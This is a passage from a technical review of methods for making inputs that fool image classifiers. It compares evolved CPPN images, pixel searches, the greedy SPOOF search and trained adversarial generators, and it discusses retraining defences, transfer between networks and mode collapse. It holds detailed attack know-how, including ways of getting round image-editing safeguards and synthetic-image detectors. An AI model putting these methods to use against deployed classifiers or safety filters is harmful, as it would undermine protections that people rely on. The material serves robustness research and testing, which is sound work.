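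One version of the evolutionary search mutated individual pixel values, and the other mutated a CPPN, a network that generates the image. Against a classifier trained on MNIST, both versions reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. Against AlexNet, the pixel version reached a median of 21.59% after 20,000 generations, while the CPPN version reached 88.11% after 5,000. For comparison, *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives AlexNet's median confidence on photographs it classifies correctly as 86.7%.

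The pixel version ran for four times as many generations, but the later ones achieved little. Each of its images had 196,608 colour values, and the chance of mutating each value started at 10% and halved every 1,000 generations. A mutation therefore changed about 19,700 values at first, but the average was below one from generation 15,000 onwards. Many of the copies made in that last quarter of the run would have been identical to their parents. Even so, the pixel version found images with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes.

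The CPPN images often contained a feature characteristic of the target class. For example, an image that AlexNet labelled a baseball had red stitching on a white background. Many of the images repeated one pattern, and removing some of the repeats usually lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. A CPPN repeats patterns easily, whereas with independent pixel mutations each copy would have to evolve separately.

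Gradient ascent on the pixels had no such difficulty. It produced mostly unrecognisable images that the same classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence. Nguyen and colleagues ran it for 20 example classes, starting each time from the average ImageNet image with faint noise added. They mention no limit on pixel values, so some of the images may have been outside the valid range. The evolutionary search was therefore at least partly responsible for the pixel version's low score, which doesn't show that AlexNet has few unstructured fooling images.

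To make the gradient images more recognisable, one variant of the search shrank every pixel's difference from the average image by 1% at each step. This made some class features visible and lowered the average confidence to 98.6%. With more blurring and a lower learning rate, many classes never reached 99% confidence. A pixel search can thus be biased towards smooth images without a generator, although here this lowered confidence somewhat.

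### Transfer between networks

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether CPPN images evolved to fool one network would fool a second with the same architecture but different random starting weights. The two networks assigned the same top label to 64.4% of the ImageNet images and 46.0% of the MNIST images. Both networks gave that label at least 99% confidence for 6.1% of the ImageNet images and 27.3% of the MNIST images.

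Changing the architecture reduced the agreement further. AlexNet agreed with GoogLeNet's label on 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet agreed with AlexNet's label on 17.3% of the images evolved for AlexNet. These rates are low but far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. Evolution could also target three networks with different architectures at once. Using their average confidence, it found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes within 4,000 generations.

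These tests used only CPPN images, so they don't show whether structured images transfer better than unstructured ones. A comparison would need images found by direct search over pixels that had reached the same confidence on the original network as the CPPN images.

### The same comparison with more queries

Gupta and colleagues repeated both evolutionary searches and then ran them for longer. They measured the budget in queries per class, the number of images shown to the classifier divided by the 1,000 target classes. The original settings gave the CPPN search 2,000 queries per class and the pixel search 8,000. The extended runs gave both 50,000. The extended runs also used a population of 1,000 images instead of 400, so they differed from the original runs in population size as well as number of generations.

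The table shows the median confidence over all classes, with the running time for the whole experiment in brackets. The last row is SPOOF, the paper's own method.

| Search and queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPNs, 2,000 | 90.81% (2.8 h) | 51.62% (2.8 h) | 79.48% (2.8 h) |
| Pixels, 8,000 | 25.89% (0.4 h) | 28.67% (0.7 h) | 95.08% (1.5 h) |
| CPPNs, 50,000 | 99.15% (73.8 h) | 81.82% (75.3 h) | 92.41% (77.8 h) |
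| Pixels, 50,000 | 99.91% (1.9 h) | 79.51% (3.1 h) | 99.49% (6.4 h) |
| SPOOF, 50,000 | 96.85% (0.2 h) | 98.02% (0.6 h) | 99.61% (1.7 h) |

With the original budgets, the results on AlexNet closely match those from 2015. With 50,000 queries per class, the large gap between CPPNs and pixels disappears. CPPNs are slightly ahead on ResNet-50, and pixels are about seven points ahead on ViT-B/16. Pixels also led on ViT-B/16 with the original settings.

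Most of the early advantage of structure was therefore limited to searches with few queries. CPPNs produced confident images for AlexNet after far fewer queries than pixel search, but pixel search could reach the same confidence with more. Saving queries matters if a service charges for each one or limits their number, but CPPNs didn't save time on Gupta and colleagues' hardware. The extended pixel search on AlexNet took 1.9 hours and reached 99.91%, while the original CPPN search took 2.8 hours and reached 90.81%.

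None of the searches in the table used gradients, so their results are limited evidence about a generator trained by gradient descent. A query returns the classifier's probabilities for one image but doesn't show which pixels to change. A CPPN helps evolution by replacing a huge number of independent choices with a few shared ones, but a gradient search already has a useful direction for every pixel. Structure may therefore help much less with gradients, and these experiments can't measure how much.

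### A greedy search over single values

SPOOF shows that a search without gradients can be simple. It starts from a black image, changes single colour values at random, and keeps a change only if it raises confidence in the target class. It works on one image per class, without a population of competing images.

Every new value is drawn from the valid range, so the search needs no bounding activation. It also tries only a small part of the image's 150,528 values, since 50,000 random picks reach about 28% of them. The median confidence of ViT-B/16 passed 95% after 13,700 queries, when the search had tried fewer than 9% of the values.

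On ResNet-50, median confidence was 18.5 points higher for SPOOF's images than for those from pixel evolution with the same number of queries. The gap between pixel evolution and CPPNs was only 2.3 points. SPOOF and pixel evolution both edit pixels directly, so on this classifier the starting image and how the search changed it mattered more than whether the image had a structured description.

Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of the starting image separately. SPOOF did best from a black image, somewhat worse from a white one and worst from random noise. Pixel evolution starts from random noise, which may explain part of its difficulty on ResNet-50. The starting image could also affect a comparison with a generator, because an untrained generator usually produces a greyish image, while a pixel search can start from any image.

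SPOOF's median confidence scores overstate its reliability. On AlexNet its median was 96.85%, but its mean was 75.42% because it did badly on a minority of classes. Extended pixel evolution had a mean of 93.76% and succeeded for 99.14% of classes, compared with 89.12% for SPOOF. An image can count as a success without high confidence. With the original settings, pixel evolution succeeded for 65.40% of AlexNet's classes, although its median confidence was only 25.89%.

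### Retraining on fooling images

One defence against fooling images is to add them to the training data as a new class and retrain the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with 9,000 CPPN images as a 1,001st ImageNet class. When they evolved new CPPN images against the retrained network, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the network's error rate on ordinary photographs stayed the same. The defence failed on MNIST, where evolution still reached a median confidence of 99.15% after 14 rounds of retraining, each with new fooling images.

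Gupta and colleagues used 12,000 fooling images and retrained only the classifier's last layer. The table shows the median confidence of new attacks on the retrained classifiers, with the share of classes fooled in brackets.

| Search and queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPNs, 2,000 | 83.97% (90.91%) | 60.05% (82.34%) | 75.42% (93.23%) |
| Pixels, 50,000 | 99.72% (98.96%) | 2.60% (35.40%) | 99.95% (100%) |
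| SPOOF, 150,000 | 97.24% (92.57%) | 99.72% (94.15%) | 99.99% (100%) |

Retraining clearly worked only for ResNet-50 against pixel evolution, whose success rate fell from 96.44% to 35.40%. SPOOF still succeeded for 94.15% of classes on the retrained ResNet-50, but with three times as many queries as pixel evolution, and three times as many as it had before retraining. Retraining therefore didn't remove ResNet-50's fooling images, but these results don't show whether SPOOF would beat pixel evolution against the retrained classifier on an equal budget.

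The two papers also report different results for CPPN images on AlexNet. Retraining reduced the median confidence by 76 points in Nguyen and colleagues' 2015 experiment, but by only 7 in Gupta and colleagues' experiment. This is probably because Gupta and colleagues froze every layer except the last, so retraining could change only how that layer combined the earlier layers' responses. Nguyen and colleagues trained their network on the enlarged dataset for about ten days, which allowed the earlier layers to learn features that distinguish CPPN images from photographs. Retraining only the last layer is therefore a weak test of the defence.

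### Recent experiments that come close

The nearest thing to a matched comparison is in *TarPro* (Shen, Quan and colleagues, 2025), which adds a small change to a photograph so that an image-editing model can't easily turn it into sexual or violent content. A small transformer generates the change, and a scaled tanh on its output limits the change to 8/255 per pixel. One experiment replaced this generator with projected gradient descent on the pixels, using the same two losses and the same limit.

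Without protection, 47.40% of the edited images contained the unwanted content. The pixel search reduced this to 12.29% and the generator to 11.07%. The generator also interfered less with harmless edits, with about a third less squared error. These gains are modest, and Shen and colleagues used different optimisers for the two searches, so the architecture may not be the only cause. The frozen network was an image editor, not a classifier.

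*Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a much larger effect for patches that make vision-language models misread infrared images. The patches consist of connected curves on a grid, so a few numbers control the whole shape. Replacing the curves with independently adjustable pixels, with the same query budget, lowered the success rate on one CLIP model from 94.33% to 30.33%, and by similar amounts on three others. However, the curves don't come from a neural network, and the budget may have been too small for pixels. The results on AlexNet looked just as one-sided until Gupta and colleagues allowed more queries.

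Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, search the latent code of a pretrained image decoder for changes that also fool other classifiers. They made adversarial examples using ResNet-50 and tested them on nine classifiers, including ResNet-50 itself. The average success rate was 89.9%, compared with 83.4% for the best competing attack. Their loss averages over random resizing and cropping, as in Athalye and colleagues' method, and enforces the limit of 16/255 on the change to each pixel only through a penalty.

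That penalty leaves room for larger changes. If no pixel changes by more than 16/255, the altered image has a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 24.05 decibels relative to the original. The images that Shaar and colleagues produced averaged 22.26 decibels, so many of them must have exceeded the limit. The researchers didn't test a pixel search with the same loss and penalty, so the decoder's own contribution is unclear.

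*Readout Representation* (2025) includes a test that replaces a deep image prior generator with direct pixel updates, but the task is to reconstruct a photograph from a classifier's internal values, not to fool the classifier. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare an untrained convolutional generator with gradient search over pixels, under matched conditions, as ways to find fooling inputs.

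### What a matched comparison must hold equal

Such a comparison would be cheap to run, because the two searches can share almost all their code. With $h$ for the generator's layers before the sigmoid, both can start from the same image:

```
draw seed z and starting weights θ
a = h(z; θ)                        # raw outputs of the untrained generator

generator search:  x = sigmoid(h(z; θ)),  update θ
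pixel search:      x = sigmoid(a),        update a
```

Using the same sigmoid bounds the pixel values equally in both methods. Copying the untrained generator's raw outputs into $a$ starts both from the same image, so neither gains an advantage there. Both methods should also use the same target classes, the same stopping confidence, and the same loss, including any averaging over distortions and any penalty for differing from a photograph.

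Matching the optimisers is harder, because the same learning rate has a different effect on weights and on pixels. Using one rate for both searches could handicap one of them. It is fairer to use the same type of optimiser, tune the learning rate separately for each search on a few classes, then compare the searches on the rest. Both plain gradient descent and Adam are worth testing, because the choice of optimiser affects a convolutional generator's bias towards certain images.

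The comparison should set a budget for both updates and running time. Each update takes one forward and one backward pass through the classifier in either search, but the generator adds its own computation. The comparison should also record the classifier's confidence at several points during the run. On AlexNet, it would have put CPPNs far ahead if it had stopped after a few thousand queries, but would have found almost no difference at 50,000.

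To help explain any difference between the generator and direct search, the tester can also shuffle the generator's output pixels in a fixed random order before passing the image to the classifier. The shuffled generator has the same weights and optimiser, but its smooth patterns now look like noise. If it does as well as the ordinary generator, spatial structure isn't the reason for the generator's success.

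### Choosing a search

Until someone runs this comparison, the choice depends mainly on what the tester needs and what access the classifier allows. A tester who needs thousands of inputs may prefer a generator trained once to produce all of them. For a single input, the evidence supports these choices:

| Situation | Suitable search | Evidence and drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| One fooling input, with gradients | Bounded pixel search | Nguyen and colleagues reached 99.99% confidence on AlexNet with a pixel search, though without a stated bound |
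| Robustness to known distortions | Pixel search or generator with a loss averaged over the distortions | Athalye and colleagues' pixel search kept the target label under 96.4% of distortions; the generator version still needs testing |
| Robustness to distortions that the tester can't simulate | Convolutional generator, or a pixel search that makes larger changes | Both beat most small-change attacks in Gittings and colleagues' tests, but their changes were easier to see |
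| Speed, with gradients | Gradient sign steps on the pixels | About a second per altered photograph, against 4.49 minutes for the generator |
| No gradients, many queries | Greedy pixel search such as SPOOF | Fast and simple, but fails for about a tenth of AlexNet's classes |
| No gradients, few queries | Evolved CPPNs | 90.81% median confidence on AlexNet after 2,000 queries per class, but slow to run, and worse than pixels on ViT-B/16 |

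## Training one generator to produce many inputs

A single-seed generator has no further use once its image exists, because its weights fit one seed and one target class. A tester who needs thousands of fooling inputs can instead train one generator on many seeds and classes, then get each new input from a single forward pass. The generator takes the target class $t$ as a second input, and the loss becomes an average over randomly drawn seeds and classes:

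$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z,t}\big[\ell(f(g_\theta(z, t)), t)\big]$$

Each update is based on the average loss over a new batch of seeds and classes, so it can improve one output while making another worse.

### The break-even point

Let $T$ be the cost of training the generator, $F$ the cost of one forward pass through it, and $S$ the cost of one separate search. Producing $n$ inputs costs $T + nF$ with the generator and $nS$ with separate searches, so the generator is cheaper when

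$$n > \frac{T}{S - F}$$

Suppose training a generator takes three hours and each forward pass takes 0.3 milliseconds. If a separate search for each input takes four minutes, the generator becomes faster overall after about 45 inputs. If each search takes one second, it becomes faster after about 10,800. Gittings and colleagues measured search times close to these for their slowest and fastest attacks on a photograph. A tester who wants 1,000 inputs and has a one-second pixel search would finish in about 17 minutes, long before the generator had finished training.

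If a share $q$ of the generator's outputs and a share $s$ of the searches succeed, the time per success is $F/q$ for the generator and $S/s$ for the search. A generator that fails half the time still needs only 0.6 milliseconds per success, plus the time to check each output with the classifier. But if it always fails for one class, more forward passes won't produce a success for that class. The training time should also include any runs used to choose the learning rate and other settings.

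### Early generators, 2017 to 2018

The first generators of this kind altered real images, and they differed mainly in what they took as input. Baluja and Fischer used a photograph as the input and trained a separate generator for each target class. They took the classifier's probabilities for the original image, set the target's probability to 1.5 times the highest one, and rescaled the result to sum to 1. They then trained the generator to make the classifier's output match these new probabilities. For example, if the classifier gives an image 90% for 3 and 10% for 8, a generator with target class 7 is trained towards 57% for 7, 38% for 3 and 4% for 8. The goal for the target class can never exceed 60%, which keeps the changes small. A fooling search would instead need the one-hot target, which gives the target class 100%. Baluja and Fischer mention this as the simplest alternative.

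On MNIST, Baluja and Fischer's fully connected generators changed the classifier's label to the chosen digit for 69.1% of images, and for 95.9% when the penalty on changing the image was ten times weaker. On ImageNet, they attacked Inception ResNet v2 with four target classes, training each generator for 6,400 steps on batches of 20 photographs. Generators that redrew the whole photograph succeeded on 56.6% to 92.1% of test images, depending on the design and the class. Two designs that added a change to the photograph succeeded on 43.2% to 85.6% for binoculars, soccer balls and zebras, but on no more than 0.2% for volcanoes. Baluja and Fischer had used volcanoes to choose the training settings, so a lack of tuning for that class doesn't explain the failure.

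Sarkar, Mahbub and colleagues (2017), in *UPSET and ANGRI*, made one network serve every target class. UPSET takes only the class as input, so it produces one pattern per class, which can be added to any image. ANGRI takes both the class and the image and can adapt the change to the image. For an altered image $\hat{x}$ and $m$ frozen classifiers, the loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln p_t^{(i)}(\hat{x}) + w \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2$$

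where $p_t^{(i)}$ is classifier $i$'s probability for the target. For UPSET, the second term uses the size of the pattern itself. On CIFAR-10, UPSET reached the chosen class for 90% to 97% of images and ANGRI for 94% to 98%, depending on the classifier. On MNIST the rates were lower, at 56% to 73% and 54% to 78%. When Sarkar and colleagues raised the penalty $w$, UPSET stopped producing patterns for 0 and 1, the two hardest digits. An average loss allows this, because it can keep falling through improvements on the other eight.

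*Generative Adversarial Perturbations* compares a pattern that has to work on every photograph with changes computed for each one. With a limit of 10 levels out of 255 per pixel, the shared patterns gave Inception-v3 the chosen label for 52.0% of ImageNet validation photographs, averaged over ten target classes. The image-specific changes reached 89.1%, and producing each one took 0.28 milliseconds. Both versions minimise the logarithm of the cross-entropy. If the logarithm applies to each image separately, it changes which images have most influence on the shared weights. With two classes, the gradient at the target's score has size

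$$\frac{1 - p}{-\ln p}$$

This value is 0.995 when the target probability is 99%, but only 0.109 when it is 0.01%, so images that already fool the classifier influence the weight updates about nine times as strongly as the hardest images. Ordinary cross-entropy instead gives the hardest images more influence.

*NAG* was the first of these generators to take a random seed, a list of ten numbers between −1 and 1. Each seed gives a different pattern, meant to work on any photograph. The fooling part of the loss is $-\ln(1 - q_c)$, where $q_c$ is the probability that the classifier assigns, after the change, to the class it chose before, so any wrong label counts as success. After training on 10,000 photographs, the generators changed the labels of 77.6% to 96.4% of 50,000 other photographs, depending on which of seven ImageNet classifiers they attacked.

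### Where such generators stand in 2025 and 2026

Later generators can target many classes, including some that were missing from their training. In *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) select the target by giving the generator an example image of it. Their method, CD-MTA, passes the altered photograph and the example through a frozen classifier and minimises one minus the cosine similarity between their values at an intermediate layer. The loss doesn't use the target's label. They trained CD-MTA on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 800, alongside two earlier methods, CGNC and GAKer. CGNC specifies the target with CLIP's representation of the class name, and GAKer uses an example image that the frozen classifier has processed.

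The table gives their training times on one graphics card with VGG-19 as the frozen classifier, and their success rates against VGG-19 on the 800 unseen classes. The break-even rows are based on the illustrative search times above.

| | CGNC | GAKer | CD-MTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training epochs | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Hours per epoch | 27.68 | 10.25 | 1.45 |
| Total hours | 276.8 | 205.0 | 72.5 |
| Break-even against four-minute searches | about 4,150 inputs | about 3,080 | about 1,090 |
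| Break-even against one-second searches | about 997,000 inputs | about 738,000 | about 261,000 |
| Success on unseen classes | 3.70% | 43.25% | 62.94% |

The fastest of these generators to train still takes three days, or about 22 minutes for each of its 200 training classes. That is reasonable for someone who needs many images of each of many classes. For a single test of one classifier, separate searches usually take less time.

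*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, treats attacks by trained generators as a separate category. Recent work has also extended these attacks beyond image classifiers. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) trains a generator against a public image encoder. *GENADA* (2026) trains one to alter time series and requires it to be at least about as fast as classical attacks.

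These methods all start from an existing input. *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data* (2026) comes closer to creating fooling inputs from scratch, because its generator produces whole samples to fool a frozen classifier. But the loss keeps those samples close to the output of a second, frozen generator that imitates real data, so they resemble real inputs.

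### Why a generator may ignore its seed

A generator trained only to fool the classifier can produce the same image for every seed. This is called mode collapse, and the loss does nothing to prevent it. For a fixed target class, let $x^*$ be a valid image with the lowest possible loss. Then for any generator,

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ell(f(g_\theta(z, t)), t)\big] \;\ge\; \ell(f(x^*), t)$$

and a generator that always outputs $x^*$ achieves equality. One image per class is therefore a perfect solution to the problem as stated, so better optimisation won't remove it. The classifier can tell the classes apart, so the loss does force the images for different classes to differ.

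The choice of seeds can also push the outputs together during training. In a single fully connected layer, a small update that changes a raw output for seed $z'$ also changes the same output for another seed $z$. The ratio of the two changes is

$$\frac{z \cdot z' + 1}{\lVert z' \rVert^2 + 1}$$

For two seeds of 784 values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, this ratio is about 197/262, or 75%, so most of what the layer learns from one seed carries over to every other seed. If the values are drawn between −1 and 1 instead, the products mostly cancel and the ratio is usually below 5%. Centring the seeds on zero is an easy way to reduce this carry-over, although deeper layers can still discard the differences between seeds.

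*Network Inversion of Convolutional Neural Nets* (2024) reports that training a generator with plain cross-entropy between the requested label and the classifier's output leads to collapse. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018) adds a second loss term to avoid a "degenerate" generator that can make only one strong pattern.

A generator can still collapse when its inputs are photographs. Baluja and Fischer's two designs that added a change to each photograph produced nearly the same change every time. One of them put a ghostly piece of a soccer ball in the same corner of every picture. The designs that redrew the photograph changed each one differently, since they also had to reproduce it.

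### Detecting collapse

A high success rate gives no warning of collapse, because 1,000 copies of one fooling image all succeed. *AdvFoolGen* makes the same point about the fooling ratio, the share of altered images whose label changes, which doesn't measure how varied the images are. The direct test is to hold the class fixed, change the seed and measure how far apart the outputs are:

```
choose a target class t
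draw 100 new seeds z[1], ..., z[100]
for each i:  x[i] = g(z[i], t), rounded to whole pixel levels
for each pair i, j:
    D[i,j] = root-mean-square pixel difference between x[i] and x[j]
report the mean of D over all pairs with i ≠ j
report, for each i, the smallest D[i,j] with j ≠ i
```

With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, two images of independent uniform noise differ by about 0.41, and one pixel level is about 0.004. The same measurement on 100 images from separate searches with different seeds would be a suitable comparison.

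The smallest distances matter because the mean can hide a partial collapse. Suppose the generator makes only two images, each for half of the seeds, and the distance between them is 0.4. The mean distance is then about 0.2, which looks acceptable, but the smallest distances are all zero because every image has an exact copy in the sample.

Pixel distances can also overstate how varied the outputs are. A striped pattern shifted by half a stripe is far from the original in pixel distance, but a person would call the two the same picture. It helps to measure distances between the values in one of the classifier's middle layers, and to look at a grid of outputs.

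Dropout must also be off in the generator during the test, because it makes outputs vary even when the seed doesn't and can hide a collapse.

The NAG paper also generated patterns at ten evenly spaced points on the line from one seed to another. The patterns changed smoothly along the line, whereas a collapsed generator would have produced the same pattern at all ten points. Each pattern changed ResNet-152's label for 87% to 88% of the test photographs.

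### Rewarding differences between outputs

To prevent collapse, NAG adds a diversity term to its loss. For a batch of $B$ photographs $x_n$ and patterns $\delta_n$, it pairs each photograph with a second pattern $\delta_{n'}$ from the same batch:

$$L_d = -\sum_{n=1}^{B} d\big(f^i(x_n + \delta_n), \, f^i(x_n + \delta_{n'})\big)$$

Here $f^i$ is the output of the classifier's layer $i$ and $d$ is a distance. Both terms use the same photograph, so any distance between them comes from the patterns. A collapsed generator has $\delta_n = \delta_{n'}$ for every pair, which makes $L_d$ zero. Patterns that produce different outputs at layer $i$ make $L_d$ negative, so producing a single pattern is no longer the best solution, provided that different patterns fool the classifier nearly as well.

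In its experiments, NAG measures cosine distance at the softmax layer and gives the fooling and diversity terms equal weight. This works because any wrong label counts as a success, so the generator can satisfy both terms by making the classifier assign photographs to different wrong classes. A generator with a chosen target can't do this, because all its images must be assigned to the same class. If two images both have 99% confidence in the target and the remaining 1% falls on different classes, the cosine distance between their softmax outputs is only about 0.0001. The diversity term then rewards almost nothing except lower confidence in the target. For targeted fooling inputs, the distance has to be measured at an earlier layer or on the pixels. Cosine distance is safer than Euclidean distance, which has no upper limit and could outweigh the fooling loss.

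The NAG paper measures diversity by counting how many classes make up 95% of the labels a classifier gives to the altered photographs. The count was 257 for NAG and 173 for an earlier method that finds one pattern at a time. This supports the claim of greater variety, but the methods differ in more than the diversity term, so a comparison with NAG trained without the term is needed to show how much it contributes. The count also measures variety in the labels, not in the patterns.

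Another kind of diversity loss only balances the classes. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025), which trains a generator to help copy a classifier, uses a term that is lowest when the classifier's predicted probabilities, averaged over a batch, are the same for every class. This stops the generator from producing only the easiest classes. But a generator that only ever produced ten images, one for each of ten classes, could still minimize this term, so it can't prevent collapse within a class.

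### Fooling inputs from scratch

Suhail and Sethi (2025) return to Kardan and Stanley's original aim in *Network Inversion for Generating Confidently Classified Counterfeits*, but use one generator for all the classes. Network inversion means finding inputs that produce a given output. Their "counterfeits" are fooling inputs that they describe as far from the training data. The generator starts from random numbers and needs no source image.

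The classifier is an ordinary convolutional network that is first trained on one dataset and then held in evaluation mode. The generator combines a random vector with a vector that encodes the wanted class, and enlarges the result through several transposed convolutions, which are convolutional layers that also upsample. When its internal grid reaches $N$ by $N$, where $N$ is the number of classes, the generator receives the class again as an extra channel in which one row or column contains ones and the rest contains zeros. The position of that row or column encodes the class. The remaining layers bring the image to 28 by 28 or 32 by 32 pixels.

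In the earlier version of the method, the class vector was a softmax of random normal values, and the position of its largest entry encoded the label. With ten standard normal values, that entry is typically only about 0.3, so a generator that made the classifier's output match the vector would produce images that the classifier labels with about 30% confidence. Suhail and Sethi replace the softmax vector with a one-hot vector, which raises the target confidence to 100%.

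Their loss has four weighted terms:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{KL}} + \beta L_{\text{CE}} + \gamma L_{\text{Cosine}} + \delta L_{\text{Ortho}}$$

The first loss term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the one-hot vector and the classifier's output, which measures how far one probability distribution is from the other. The second is cross-entropy. The third penalises cosine similarity between the features of different generated images, and the fourth pushes those features towards being orthogonal.

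The four terms probably serve only two purposes. For a one-hot target $e_t$ and classifier output $p$,

$$\text{KL}(e_t \,\Vert\, p) = 1 \cdot \ln \frac{1}{p_t} = -\ln p_t$$

which is exactly the cross-entropy. If both terms use the same one-hot target, they amount to a single term with weight $\alpha + \beta$, and the higher confidence comes from the change of target, not from the added divergence.

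The last two terms also overlap. Orthogonality losses usually use the Gram matrix, which holds the inner product of every pair of feature vectors. When the vectors have length 1, these inner products are the cosine similarities that the third term already penalises. Suhail and Sethi also use heavy dropout in the generator to increase variety. They don't report results with each of these parts removed, so it isn't clear which ones prevent collapse.

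The method was tested on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), SVHN and CIFAR-10. The results consist of example images for all ten classes of each dataset. The classifier's confidence in these images is close to 100%, though they look unlike the training data. This shows that one convolutional generator can produce fooling inputs for every class of a small classifier.

Suhail and Sethi show example images but give no success rate over many seeds, so the images could be typical or the best of a large number. They also don't measure the distances between outputs for the same class, which would show whether the diversity terms work. They base their claim that the images are far from the training data on how the images look. No term in the loss pushes the images away from the training data, and the paper doesn't report distances to the nearest training images or judgements by people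 who hadn't seen the labels. All of these measurements would be easy to make, because the trained generator needs only 1,000 forward passes to produce 1,000 more images.

### New images, classes and classifiers

A generator may work well on the inputs it trained with and fail on others. This is easy to avoid with random seeds, since each training batch can use new ones and a test can draw more. Photographs are limited, and the number used in training matters. NAG trained generators against ResNet-152 on different numbers of photographs and tested them on 50,000 others. The last row gives the average for three classifiers not used in training.

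| Training photographs | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels changed on ResNet-152 | 61.5% | 73.2% | 78.2% | 87.2% | 91.2% |
| Labels changed on other classifiers | 39.5% | 45.1% | 51.9% | 62.9% | 67.5% |

The result can also depend on when training stops. AdvFoolGen's fooling ratio on CIFAR-10 varied between 68.5% and 78.4% across epochs. Choosing the best epoch on the test images would inflate the result, so the choice needs a separate set of images. NAG used 1,000 held-out photographs for this.

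Gonçalves and colleagues devised a test for generators that fail on new classes. They made 40,000 altered photographs aimed at the 800 unseen ImageNet classes and examined the ones the classifier got wrong. With CGNC and GAKer, about 30% of the wrong labels belonged to the 200 training classes. With random noise, the figure was about 20%, which is also the training classes' share of all 1,000 classes. The two older methods were therefore partly pushing images towards the training classes instead of the requested class. CD-MTA's figure was close to that for noise.

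Success rates on other datasets also need to be compared with chance. On SVHN, which has ten classes, Gonçalves and colleagues report 15.7% to 19.3% for CD-MTA and about 9.8% for CGNC. Giving every image a random label would score 10%. CGNC also scored close to 10% on two other ten-class datasets and close to 1% on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, so it apparently transferred no information about the target class. CD-MTA did better than chance on SVHN and CIFAR-100, but it scored only 5.8% to 6.7% on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. A rate below chance is possible because many altered images keep their original label, which is never the requested one.

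Results also drop when the classifier changes. The first two rows of the table count only the chosen label as a success, while the last two count any change of label. The last column covers generators trained against several classifiers and tested on others.

| Generator | Classifier used in training | Other classifiers | Other classifiers, after training on several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baluja and Fischer, MNIST | 82.5% | 7.7% to 28.9% | 34.7% and 64.1% (trained on three) |
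| ANGRI, CIFAR-10 | 94% to 98% | 4% to 75% | 8% to 94% (trained on two) |
| *NAG*, ImageNet | 77.6% to 96.4% | 47.1% to 81.3% | 76.4% on average (trained on four) |
| *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, shared patterns, ImageNet | 79.5% to 94.9% | 30.6% to 89.6% | 54.1% (trained on two) |

Damaging a photograph enough to change its label is easier than producing a particular label, so the higher transfer rates in the last two rows don't show that those generators are better. Fooling inputs made from scratch have no original label to change, so only the stricter count, of inputs that receive a particular label, applies to them.

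Similar architectures help transfer but don't guarantee it. Baluja and Fischer's generator succeeded on only 15.7% of images against a classifier with the same architecture as the one it was trained against but different initial weights. Transfer between two networks can also depend on which one is used for training. In Sarkar and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, ANGRI trained against a residual network reached the chosen class for 75% of images on a plain convolutional network, but training against the convolutional network gave only 5% on the residual one.

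Training against several classifiers usually improves transfer, but the gain depends on which classifiers are used. NAG trained one generator against four classifiers with different designs. That generator beat all four generators trained against a single classifier, which had average fooling rates of 60.2% to 71.3% on the same three unseen classifiers. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* combines VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have nearly the same design, and this raised the fooling rate on ResNet-152 only from 52.2% to 54.1%.

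The test for transfer is to leave one classifier out of training and then try the generator on it. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) applies the same idea to data. It trains an attack on detectors of synthetic images without any images from one image generator, and finds that the attack usually still works on that generator's images.

A tester examining only one classifier doesn't need the generator to transfer to others, but retraining that classifier can have the same effect as replacing it. The old generator may then fail because it no longer matches the classifier, even if the new version has just as many fooling inputs. For a fair test, the tester has to train the generator again, which adds another $T$, whereas separate searches have no training to repeat.

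## Testing a classifier and reading the result

In 2016, Kardan and Stanley ran the same search against a conventional network and a network with their COOL output layer, and compared the success rates. A successful search produces an image that fools the classifier, which anyone can inspect. If a search fails, the tester can't tell whether no such image exists or the search didn't find it.

### How COOL computes confidence

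A conventional classifier has one output unit per class. A COOL classifier has $\omega$ units per class, and a single softmax covers all the units of all the classes. In training, each unit of the correct class has a target of $1/\omega$ and every other unit has a target of 0. To score a class, the finished classifier multiplies the values of that class's units and rescales the product so that it can't exceed 1:

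$$P = \omega^\omega \, y_1 y_2 \cdots y_\omega$$

With two units per class, the scaling factor is $2^2 = 4$. If both units output 0.5, the confidence is 0.25 × 4 = 1. If they output 0.7 and 0.3, their sum is still 1, but the confidence drops to 0.21 × 4 = 0.84. At 0.9 and 0.1, it is only 0.36. Confidence is therefore high only when a class's units have similar outputs.

The units start with different random weights, and training makes them agree only on the training data. They may disagree on inputs far from that data, which would give an unfamiliar input low confidence for every class. Kardan and Stanley argue that competition through the softmax keeps the units different.

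*The Competitive Overcomplete Output Layer*, a web page about an independent reimplementation, questions this. It shows that the gradient pushes each unit of the correct class towards its share of $1/\omega$ and no further, and reports that the units' weights usually become more similar during training. On random inputs, its MNIST network's scores summed to more than 0.995 on average, so the network hardly rejected noise. Raising the standard deviation of the output layer's starting weights from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered that sum to about 0.35, but also lowered accuracy from 99.42% to 99.06%. COOL's ability to reject unfamiliar inputs may therefore depend heavily on how much the units differ at the start.

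### The 2016 experiment

Kardan and Stanley trained a conventional network and a COOL network on 50,000 MNIST images. Both had two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 400 units, with sigmoid activations throughout. The conventional network had 10 output units and the COOL network had 100, ten per digit.

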